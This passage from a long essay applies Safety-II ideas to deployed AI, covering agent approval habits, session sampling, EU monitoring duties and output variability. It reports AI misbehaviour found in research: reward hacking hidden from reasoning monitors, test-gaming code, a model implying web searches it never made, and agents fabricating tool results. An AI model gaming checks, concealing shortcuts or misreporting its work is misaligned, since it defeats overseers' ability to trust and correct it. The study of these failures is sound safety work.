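After the researchers took the AI away, neither Norwegian group did significantly worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided work was measured. Their decline may have come from a habit of searching less actively, which would wear off once a doctor stopped using AI. Or it may have had nothing to do with AI, since the patients or the season could have differed between the two periods.

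The Norwegian results make a lasting loss of skill as large as the fall in Poland unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The less experienced doctors had an average of about 17 months between the first and last phases to improve through practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

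Colonoscopy is also a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctor still steers the camera and looks at the screen, whereas the operators Bainbridge described had largely stopped doing the job themselves. Sillito and Pope's outage reports include a closer match, in which engineers struggled to restore a service by hand, but this is a single case.

People can rely too much on AI without losing any skill. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment in which doctors read chest X-rays with advice. Wrong advice made them less accurate whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert, so part of the problem is how people treat advice in general. In another experiment, with 199 people, screens that forced users to think harder about the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Users liked those screens less, so a company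 that competes on how pleasant its product is to use has little reason to adopt them.

### Explaining a mistake without excusing the product

Suppose an agent asks to run a command, the developer approves it without reading it, and the command deletes customer records. Someone studying user error would find that the developer ignored a warning, and might recommend training in the risks. The survey gives little reason to expect this training to help much, because developers who had heard of problems approved more commands without looking than those who hadn't.

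Under Safety-II, the investigator would also watch ordinary sessions in which nothing went wrong. They would count how many approval requests a developer gets in a day and how many of those matter, and see what developers do instead of reading them. Fifty-seven per cent of the developers surveyed watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, which may catch some of what they miss when approving requests. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without reading the request. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison gives people something concrete to check, and that agents could show a similar preview before they act. They did not test this, but it is more promising than another warning.

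Researchers who watched ordinary work would also notice the doctor who says "right arm" to the microphone. They would miss her if they studied only errors, because her notes are correct.

The same way of thinking can protect a bad product. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of generative AI in an organisation, explores workarounds as a way of fitting AI into people's work rather than as disobedience. That is fair to the users, but a vendor could present every correction as proof that people and AI work well together. The vendor would then have no reason to fix the fault, and a doctor using the product would have to keep correcting it without being paid for the time. Kroll and colleagues object that many current approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto frontline developers and the people who use the tools.

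Leveson's three requirements, that people can notice a danger, act in time and recover, help distinguish a reasonable adjustment from an excuse. A doctor who reads a draft soon after the visit will probably notice a diagnosis of diabetes that nobody mentioned. The doctor is less likely to notice what the draft leaves out, so relying on review alone to catch omissions is unreasonable. A developer who approves a destructive command may have no way to recover the data, so the designer should block the command or make it reversible. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 59 per cent of the 175 usable answers mentioned firmer limits, a clearer view of the agent's actions, or a way to undo them.

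*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers use project files to record what they learn from supervising an agent, and these files guide the agent's later work. This helps the team, but the company that makes the agent doesn't benefit unless somebody passes the lessons on. A hospital could keep a similar list of corrections to its AI scribe's notes, including the time each one takes, and ask the vendor to fix errors such as confusing patients with their spouses before the hospital renews the contract.

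## Learning from the ordinary operation of deployed AI systems

A hospital's list of corrections to its AI scribe's notes covers only the errors its own doctors noticed. The company that makes the scribe could learn from every hospital that uses it, including from the notes that nobody had to correct. But much of what AI developers learn starts with a failure, when a user complains or a filter flags a conversation and engineers find and fix the cause. Under Safety-II, a developer would also study a regular sample of ordinary sessions, each from the user's first request to the AI system's last action on it. An organisation that deploys another company's system, such as the hospital, could study its own sessions in the same way.

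Public collections of failures can't replace records of ordinary use. The AI Incident Database, for example, gathers reports of harm, which are useful for finding out what can go wrong. But its editors have no count of how often people used the systems involved, so they can't calculate rates of harm. Suppose they receive 20 reports about a medical chatbot one year and 40 the next. If people used the chatbot five times as much in the second year, the rate of reported harm fell by 60 per cent. If they used it equally often, the rate doubled, but this could be because the chatbot caused harm more often or because journalists became more interested in it.

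### Sampling sessions that went well

Suppose that a group of clinics uses an AI assistant to book appointments by telephone. The case and its numbers are invented. The assistant handles 200,000 sessions a month, and in about 100 of them the clinics later hear that it booked the wrong patient. The team responsible could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 400 sessions at random from those that nobody reported as wrong.
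2. Describe how each booking succeeded, including what the caller did to help.
3. Record every correction and recovery, such as a caller repeating a date or the assistant noticing a clash.
4. Look for the same features in the 100 failed sessions.
5. Change the assistant, or the conditions in which people use it, and check the result.

The team finds that 40 of the 100 failures involved someone booking for a relative, compared with 20 of the 400 successes. Since 20 sessions are too few to show how such bookings usually succeed, the team draws another 200 of them. In 140 of these, the caller gave the relative's date of birth without being asked. Only 4 of the 40 callers in the failed sessions had done so. Scaled up to the whole month, the figures are roughly these:

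| Type of booking | Successes | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| For oneself | 190,000 | 60 | 0.03% |
| For a relative, date of birth given | 7,000 | 4 | 0.06% |
| For a relative, date of birth not given | 3,000 | 36 | 1.2% |

The successes provide the comparison group that any such analysis needs, and they also suggest the remedy. An engineer who read only the failures would have noticed the bookings for relatives, but would have had little reason to consider dates of birth. If the assistant asked for a date of birth whenever somebody booked for a relative, and this reduced the failure rate to 0.06 per cent, the monthly total of failures would fall from 100 to about 66.

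Callers who volunteer a date of birth may also be more careful in other ways, in which case the question would help less. A software team can check this far more easily than a hospital ward or an airline, by having the assistant ask the question in a random half of sessions. After a month, the team would expect about 20 wrong bookings for relatives in the half without the question and 3 in the half with it.

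The sample can also reveal errors that nobody reported. If the assistant had booked the wrong kind of appointment in 4 of the 400 apparently successful sessions, the clinics would estimate about 2,000 such mistakes a month. With a sample of that size, the true number could be from about 500 to 5,000, but even 500 is five times the number of failures they had heard about.

Reviewers can find these mistakes because they can compare the booking with what the caller asked for. Many AI products are harder to check. A reviewer can't tell whether an AI scribe left out a symptom without a recording of the consultation, and a conversation in which someone thanks a chatbot for wrong medical advice looks like a success. Users also work around known faults, for example by rewording a request in advance, and these workarounds don't show up as corrections. A developer therefore needs experts to check some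 of the sampled answers and should also interview some users.

### What developers already measure

Reading people's conversations invades their privacy, even if the purpose is safety. In December 2024 Anthropic described a partial solution called Clio, which uses the company's AI model, Claude, to analyse conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Claude then describes each group, and analysts see only the descriptions of groups above a minimum size.

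Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations and found that people most often wanted help with coding, writing and research. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy when tested on invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew. The company also used Clio to check its safety filters and found that they sometimes flagged harmless requests, such as a job seeker asking for résumé advice, which it would not have noticed by looking only at confirmed misuse.

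Clio is better at showing what people use the model for than how well the model performs. A summary of a conversation about a child's fever is unlikely to preserve a misplaced decimal point in the dose. The minimum group size protects privacy by hiding anything that only a few people do, so analysts may also miss a rare but dangerous use. To find errors like the wrong dose, a developer would need a smaller sample of full conversations from users who had agreed to a review, and those users may differ from everyone else.

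Anthropic has also measured how people use agents. In February 2026 it reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in, which would be a sensible adjustment if they catch the same mistakes. The company did not compare how the sessions turned out, so it is unclear whether they do.

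Developers can also build tests from ordinary sessions. In December 2025 OpenAI described taking ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details and the last answer, and having a newer model write that answer instead. Reviewers can then look for misconduct before the newer model is released, and the model is less likely to behave as it would in an obvious test. The method revealed that the model was using its browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for something, a habit nobody had thought to test for. A fault in training had rewarded superficial use of the web.

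Much of the other monitoring is closer to Safety-I. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes monitoring after release as one of several safeguards that developers layer so that the failure of one does less damage. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers post-launch monitoring and action against users' accounts under a single heading. Such monitoring is necessary, but a team looking for abusers has no reason to study how ordinary sessions succeed.

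Software engineers often learn from success only because something else has failed. Sillito and Pope found that some of the lessons in companies' outage reports came from actions that had worked, and others from problems that could have occurred but didn't. Engineers could learn the same things without an outage if someone set aside the time.

### One practice for each ability

Hollnagel's four abilities can help a developer decide what to do with a programme of this kind. One practice for each would be:

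- **Responding:** Rehearse going back to the previous version of the model, and time it. In one outage that Sillito and Pope studied, engineers decided against undoing a recent change and concluded afterwards that undoing it is usually right.
- **Monitoring:** Review a new random sample every week by the same criteria, and track how often users have to correct each type of task.
- **Anticipating:** Run recent real requests through the next model before releasing it, and add requests from groups about to get access, such as a new country's users.
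- **Learning:** After each change, draw another sample and check whether the corrections it was meant to prevent have become rarer.

A developer is most likely to neglect the last of these, because a team that has shipped a fix usually wants to start on the next one. Without it, the company may keep shipping fixes while users go on correcting the same mistakes.

### Voting questions before the midterms

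Outsiders can sample an AI product too, by asking it questions and checking the answers. A nonprofit did this before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 close races. The researchers used Google's most common autocomplete suggestions word for word, so the questions resembled what voters ask.

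In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. The platforms gave no usable answer to 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

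The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also ran its own small test, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises. Reporters posed as three kinds of New York voter and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry, or asked again, four of the five gave at least one of the voters a list of candidates. A reviewer who sampled only the first answers would have seen only refusals, which is a reason to sample whole sessions.

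An outside test gives an error rate for the questions that the researchers chose, but not the number of voters misled. Only the companies know how often people ask such questions. Anthropic told NPR that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. That figure does not cover questions about deadlines and polling places, where the errors were. If a company published how often people ask about voting logistics and how often its answers are wrong, others could estimate the harm.

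Anthropic also objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from that interface and the website and found them similar. Outside researchers could avoid this kind of dispute by testing the product that voters use, although putting thousands of questions to a website is harder.

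The platforms also changed during the study. Over the whole period, they cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. An average across the months would therefore describe a mixture of products, some of which no longer existed by election day. Developers have the same difficulty with their own samples, because a difference between March and June may reflect a new model, different users or a change in what people ask. Running a fixed set of old requests through each version helps to separate changes in the model from changes in its users and their requests.

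A good answer must be complete and consistent as well as accurate. States United's *AI and Elections*, another study before the midterms, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave voters incomplete and inconsistent answers even as the platforms became more accurate. A voter who learns the right date but not that they need to bring identification may still be unable to vote.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

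A session can also end well because the AI system did something its developer would not want. Developers train models by rewarding answers that score well, and a model sometimes finds a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch these shortcuts.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

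*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report stating that features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, so the model was not taking fewer shortcuts. If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Even so, a monitoring team that searched the reasoning for words about shortcuts would have reported a great improvement.

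This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so it does not show how common hidden shortcuts are in Google's products. The cause is fairly clear, however, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning. A company that punished staff for reporting workarounds would probably get the same result, and Leveson described something similar in organisations that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents.

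Reviewers of ordinary sessions should look at what an agent did, including the commands it ran and the files it changed, as well as its answer and explanation. They could also repeat the task with a slightly different test. Code that solves the problem should still pass, while code written only to satisfy the original test will often fail.

The measure of success can also be wrong. Kroll and colleagues describe an American health care system that used machine learning to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers used treatment cost as a proxy for how ill a patient was. Because Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, the system underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. A reviewer who judged ordinary cases by the accuracy of the cost predictions would not have found the problem.

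### Monitoring as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to use it to check that the systems still comply with the Act. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI that forms part of certain medical devices. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents.

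It is not entirely clear whether Article 72 applies yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products as 2 August 2028.

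However, the European Commission had proposed to postpone only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 72 is in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of systems embedded in products. The postponed sections set out which systems count as high-risk and what requirements they must meet. Until those sections apply, providers must monitor compliance with requirements not yet in force, so the duty will probably have little practical effect.

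Article 72 is closer to Safety-II than a duty to report incidents is, because it covers performance in general. But its purpose is to check compliance, and a system can comply with every rule and still be dangerous. Under Article 82, in the amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke (2026), authorities that find that a compliant high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must require the company to remove that risk. Evidence from ordinary sessions would be one of the better ways to find such a system, because a provider looking only for breaches would miss it.

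### What ordinary sessions reveal about rare catastrophes

No feasible amount of uneventful operation can show that a widely used AI system will not cause a catastrophe. If a sample of 400 sessions contains no catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent. Automated review can cover far more sessions, but if software checked 10 million and found no catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10 million, or 300 catastrophes a year for a product with a billion sessions a year. That estimate also assumes that the software would recognise a catastrophe.

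Ordinary sessions are more useful for measuring how much protection is left. Suppose a company would lose all its customer records if a developer approved a coding agent's destructive command without reading it and the backup did not work. This may never have happened, but the company can count how often developers approve destructive commands within two seconds, and it can test its backups every week. It should also check whether the two weaknesses occur together, because a team in a hurry may neglect both.

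A purely random sample of agent actions is an inefficient way to study irreversible ones, because they are rare. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic examined nearly a million agent actions and classed about 0.8 per cent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a random sample of 400 actions would contain about three irreversible ones. A developer should therefore sample irreversible actions much more heavily than the rest and check what would have stopped each one if it had been a mistake.

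Observation does not help if nobody acts on it. Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of Challenger were not freak accidents, because people knew about the hazards beforehand but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. If the same is true of AI companies, they may gain more from giving the people who review their systems' ordinary operation the authority to delay a release than from giving them a larger sample to review.

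A good record can also mislead people when conditions change. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. An AI developer reasons similarly if it treats a model's good behaviour in a chat window as evidence that the model is safe to run a company's servers.

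Some dangers may not show up in ordinary sessions. A developer could read a million conversations about chemistry homework and learn almost nothing about how a model would respond to a skilled person who wanted help with a weapon. If a model behaved well only when it was likely to be observed, observing more sessions would improve its record without making anyone safer. For these cases a developer needs the hazard analysis that Leveson recommends, and tests that deliberately create conditions users have not yet created.

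## Experiments on variable AI output: resource or hazard

A developer who reviews an ordinary session sees only one of the ways it could have gone, because an AI model given the same request again would often answer differently, and an agent might take different actions. This variability is a little like the performance variability that Hollnagel wants managers to study and manage rather than remove. Whether developers should treat it the same way depends on where the variability comes from and what happens to each answer.

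### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses those probabilities to draw one token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores. One different token early on can therefore lead to a different paragraph or, in an agent, a different action.

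A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1, they have about 78, 20 and 2 per cent at 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19 per cent at 2. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

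Setting a model's temperature to zero should make every run identical, but usually it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and 8 said New York City.

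The differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers slightly changes the total. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the order of addition changes with the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The effect is tiny, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 50.0 per cent and "butter" 49.9.

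Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the new software took 42 seconds to process a set of requests that normally took 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the software that companies use to run models has begun to include such methods.

Agents' behavior also varies for reasons unrelated to the model. Web pages and databases change between runs, a tool may respond too slowly, and the agent may retrieve different documents. Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a seed, the number that lets software repeat the same random draws, does not stop a web page from changing.

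### One success in several runs, or success every time

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is 1−(1−p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p = 0.9 and k = 8, at least one run is practically certain to succeed, but all eight succeed only 43 per cent of the time.

A majority vote improves on a single run only if the model is right more often than wrong. The table gives the chance that a vote of five runs is correct, meaning that at least three of them are right.

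| Success rate per run | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.999% | 59% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 17% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 92% | 1% | 32% |

Which column matters depends on the use. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70 per cent of the time. It has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but only a 34 per cent chance of getting all three right. If each attempt is for a different passenger, the 97 per cent figure is of little use, because one passenger's correct rebooking does not help the others.

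Evaluators must estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the usual method for estimating the chance of at least one success, which considers every possible subset of the runs of a given size. If 6 of 10 runs succeeded, there are 120 ways to choose three of them, and 4 of these contain only failures, so the estimated chance of at least one success in three runs is 97 per cent. The same method gives 17 per cent for all three succeeding. Cubing the observed 60 per cent success rate would give 22 per cent, but with few runs this shortcut overstates an agent's reliability on average.

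### Why repeated runs fail together

Applying the formulas to an average over many tasks can be badly misleading. Suppose one agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth. Both average 90 per cent, but over eight runs of each task, the first agent gets every run right on 43 per cent of tasks and the second on 90 per cent. Rerunning the second agent never helps, although its owner could find the tasks it always fails and give them to someone else.

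Real models are somewhere in between. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed an older open model with an average success rate of 27 per cent on 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96 per cent of the time. The figure calculated from the measured success rate for each problem is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

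Asking different models doesn't solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. They learned from much of the same text, and some wrong answers are likely to come from any of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors weaken a vote. If n voters have an average correlation of γ, they are worth about n/(1+(n−1)γ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured much higher correlations when small models made rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones, and thirty from different models about 1.65. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026)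 reached a similar result for AI models that grade other models' work.

A majority vote can therefore do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, and in a vote that agreement counts in favour of the wrong option.

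### Choosing among answers with a checker

Variable output is most useful when there is a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, comes close to this ideal because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, tested two current models on 244 competition problems. Claude Haiku 5.5 proved 55.7 per cent with one attempt at each problem and 71.7 per cent with five. GPT-6 Luna improved from 48.4 to 61.1 per cent. The extra attempts do little harm, since nobody has to act on a proof that Lean rejects.

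Five attempts still solved far fewer problems than the simple formula predicts. The formula gives 98 per cent, but it assumes that every problem is equally hard for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Acharya and colleagues did better by using Lean's feedback on the failed attempts. Their system keeps the steps that Lean accepted, shows the model the error message and asks it to finish the proof from there. This raised the totals to 86.9 and 82.8 per cent. The comparison with five attempts is not quite fair, because the system could make as many as 60 further attempts per problem. However, a rival method that made six more rounds of attempts without showing the model Lean's feedback solved only two more problems with one model and four more with the other.

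The error messages accounted for only four or five of the additional proofs. Many others came from knowing where an attempt had failed. Simple automatic repairs to the failing step of rejected proofs, made without calling the model again, solved 10 more problems for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 17 for GPT-6 Luna. In mathematics, then, random variation supplied a useful first batch of attempts, but most of the rest required responding to what had gone wrong.

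Few tasks have a checker as good as Lean. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, can pass a faulty program, and an AI judge can approve a plausible mistake. Iyengar shows that such errors limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Suppose that on a given task, a share p of the system's answers are correct, and the checker accepts a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. If the system submits one accepted answer at random, its chance of being right cannot exceed tp/(tp+f(1−p)), however many answers it draws.

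Suppose a checker accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. On a question the model gets right 30 per cent of the time, the ceiling on accuracy among accepted answers is 79 per cent. On a harder question, which the model gets right 5 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 32 per cent, so about two of every three accepted answers would be wrong. If the checker accepted only 1 per cent of wrong answers, the ceilings would rise to 97 and 83 per cent. A company in this position should spend money on a better checker before paying for more attempts.

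Experiments show the same gap between producing a right answer and picking it out. In Iyengar's reanalysis of the older model's mathematics results, with enough attempts at least one was right on 98 per cent of problems, but majority voting never picked the right answer on much more than 43 per cent. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60.3 to 68.9 per cent, but the share for which the system chose the right answer rose only from 37.9 to 38.0 per cent.

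Using a second AI model as the judge brings back the problem of shared errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were marked correct by at least six of eight AI judges. Adding more judges would mostly have repeated the mistake. Repeated attempts also help people who want to misuse a model, because a safeguard that usually works may fail on one of many tries.

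### When somebody acts on every answer

When an AI agent issues refunds or edits a database, often nothing checks its output before it takes effect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets, general research and airline customer service. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it.

Agents that could do a task often did not succeed on every run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Across the models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

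An agent can be consistent in this sense and still perform badly. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p−1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails all five scores 1, the highest possible score. A buyer therefore needs to see the success rate too. The advantage of consistent failure is that somebody can discover it before deployment and keep the agent away from that task.

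*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, found both patterns among recent models. In the "stop" category, GPT-6 Astra solved a task on all three attempts if it solved it at all. In the "divert" category, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts, and the failures kept recurring. Reducing randomness would do little for failures like these. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, a distinction that requires running each task more than once.

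Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when nobody reviews its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to a programmer who checks its code, but unacceptable as an unattended customer service system. This is right only if the programmer actually checks the code, and most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues often approved some kinds of action without checking.

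Variation can also be unfair when no answer is clearly wrong. If two customers send the same complaint and the agent offers one a refund and refers the other to a colleague, the second customer has reason to object, even if company policy allows either response.

### Noise and adjustment

Sampling noise occurs without any change in conditions, so Hollnagel's case for leaving people room to adjust does not cover it. It is more like the tired pharmacist misreading a label than the other pharmacist responding to a late delivery.

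An agent that changes its plan when a tool fails is a better comparison. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares. In most runs, Kraishan introduced one fault into a tool call: a timeout, an unavailable tool, a renamed input, or a wrong value in the right format. Kraishan also ran each task without faults to measure how much the results varied anyway.

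| Condition | Ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run | Agent treated the tool's result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 91.6% |
| Tool unavailable | 39.9% | 91.2% |
| Renamed input | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Wrong value | 60.4% | 58.8% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. Even without a fault, 37 per cent of runs ended differently from another fault-free run, so the figure of about 40 per cent for runs with a timeout does not indicate serious damage. Only the unavailable tool clearly made things worse. After the other explicit faults, agents reached their usual result about as often as in fault-free runs, so they must usually have responded in some useful way, if only by trying again.

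However, agents missed wrong values in about four runs out of ten. The final state was often still correct because the false value affected only what the agent told the user, but this could mean telling a customer the wrong balance.

Changing the plan more often did not help. In each of three model families, Kraishan compared a model that reasons at length before acting with one that does not. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often, but treated fewer results as problems and recovered no more often. This measure of replanning is weak evidence of adjustment, because an agent's next action will often differ from its last one when nothing has gone wrong, and Kraishan did not calculate the measure for fault-free runs.

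In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate replanning from blind trial and error. They placed faults at chosen points in 400 tasks, gave every model the same faulty response, and worked out all the valid ways to finish each task. Recovery was around 37 per cent lower when the fault produced a plausible wrong answer instead of an error message.

They also tried prompts that warned the models about possible failures. When a tool gave one wrong answer and then worked normally, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 7 to 43 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6 to 28. It barely affected either model's success on tasks without faults, so it changed how the agents responded to trouble rather than improving their performance in general. Kraishan found no effect from asking two Claude models to check each result, so the wording or the model probably matters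 a lot.

An agent can also respond to conditions in a harmful way. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes make up a result after a tool fails, even when they can see the error message. This is an adjustment in Hollnagel's sense, since the agent gets the job done, or appears to, despite an obstacle. Like the nurse who bought her own stamps, the agent hides the obstacle from anyone who could remove it, although her forms did arrive and the agent's result is made up.

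### Hold the conditions fixed, then change them

A single session seldom shows whether an agent's unusual action was noise or adjustment. A developer can find out by experiment:

1. Run the same task many times with the same model, instructions, data and tool responses. Any differences are noise.
2. Change one condition that should affect the plan, such as blocking a tool, and run the task as many times again.
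3. Restore the condition, change something that should not matter, such as the wording of the request, and repeat.
4. Check whether the agent's response in each case was a good one.

Suppose two agents answer customers' questions about parcels. Both normally check the courier's live system but can use a warehouse database instead.

| Agent | Runs out of 100 using the warehouse database, courier's system working | Same, courier's system down | Share of all variation due to the change in conditions |
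|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 90 | 56% |
| B | 15 | 17 | Less than 0.1% |

Agent A adjusts when conditions change, and its 15 uses of the database under normal conditions are noise. Agent B uses the database at random, and hardly more often when the database is needed. An observer who happened to see agent B switch to the database during an outage might well have recorded the switch as resilient behaviour.

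The last column comes from splitting the total variance into variance within conditions and variance between them. Researchers already do something similar. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asks each question ten times in the same words, and then in 30 different wordings at temperature zero. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) examined simulated traffic in which language models drove the cars, to see whether differences between cars reflected stable driving styles. In most runs, a car's behaviour varied more from one decision to the next than it did between cars, so most of the apparent variety was noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) acknowledges that one run per condition is not enough to separate noise from the effect of the wording.

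The third step is necessary because a change in output can be systematic and still useless. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with deliberately introduced technical faults, but many did worse when given rephrased instructions. A customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same result as one who writes "cancel my subscription". Lowering the temperature will not help if the two phrasings reliably produce different results.

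*Bench2Robust* (2026) offers a good set of conditions for the second step, including random faults, a blocked tool with a working alternative, and a case in which every workable route is closed. In that last case the agent should stop and tell the user, because any report of success would be made up.

This experiment is far easier with software than with people, because a developer can replay recorded tool responses and change one of them. Nobody can run the same shift on a hospital ward 100 times with the same patients, which is partly why Safety-II researchers have had trouble telling useful adjustments from bad habits.

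### Reducing noise without losing adjustment

A developer can remove much of the noise and keep the adjustment, because responding to conditions does not require randomness. A thermostat always does the same thing at the same temperature and still responds when the room gets cold. An agent running at a sampling temperature of zero can still change its plan when a tool returns an error, because the error becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next step.

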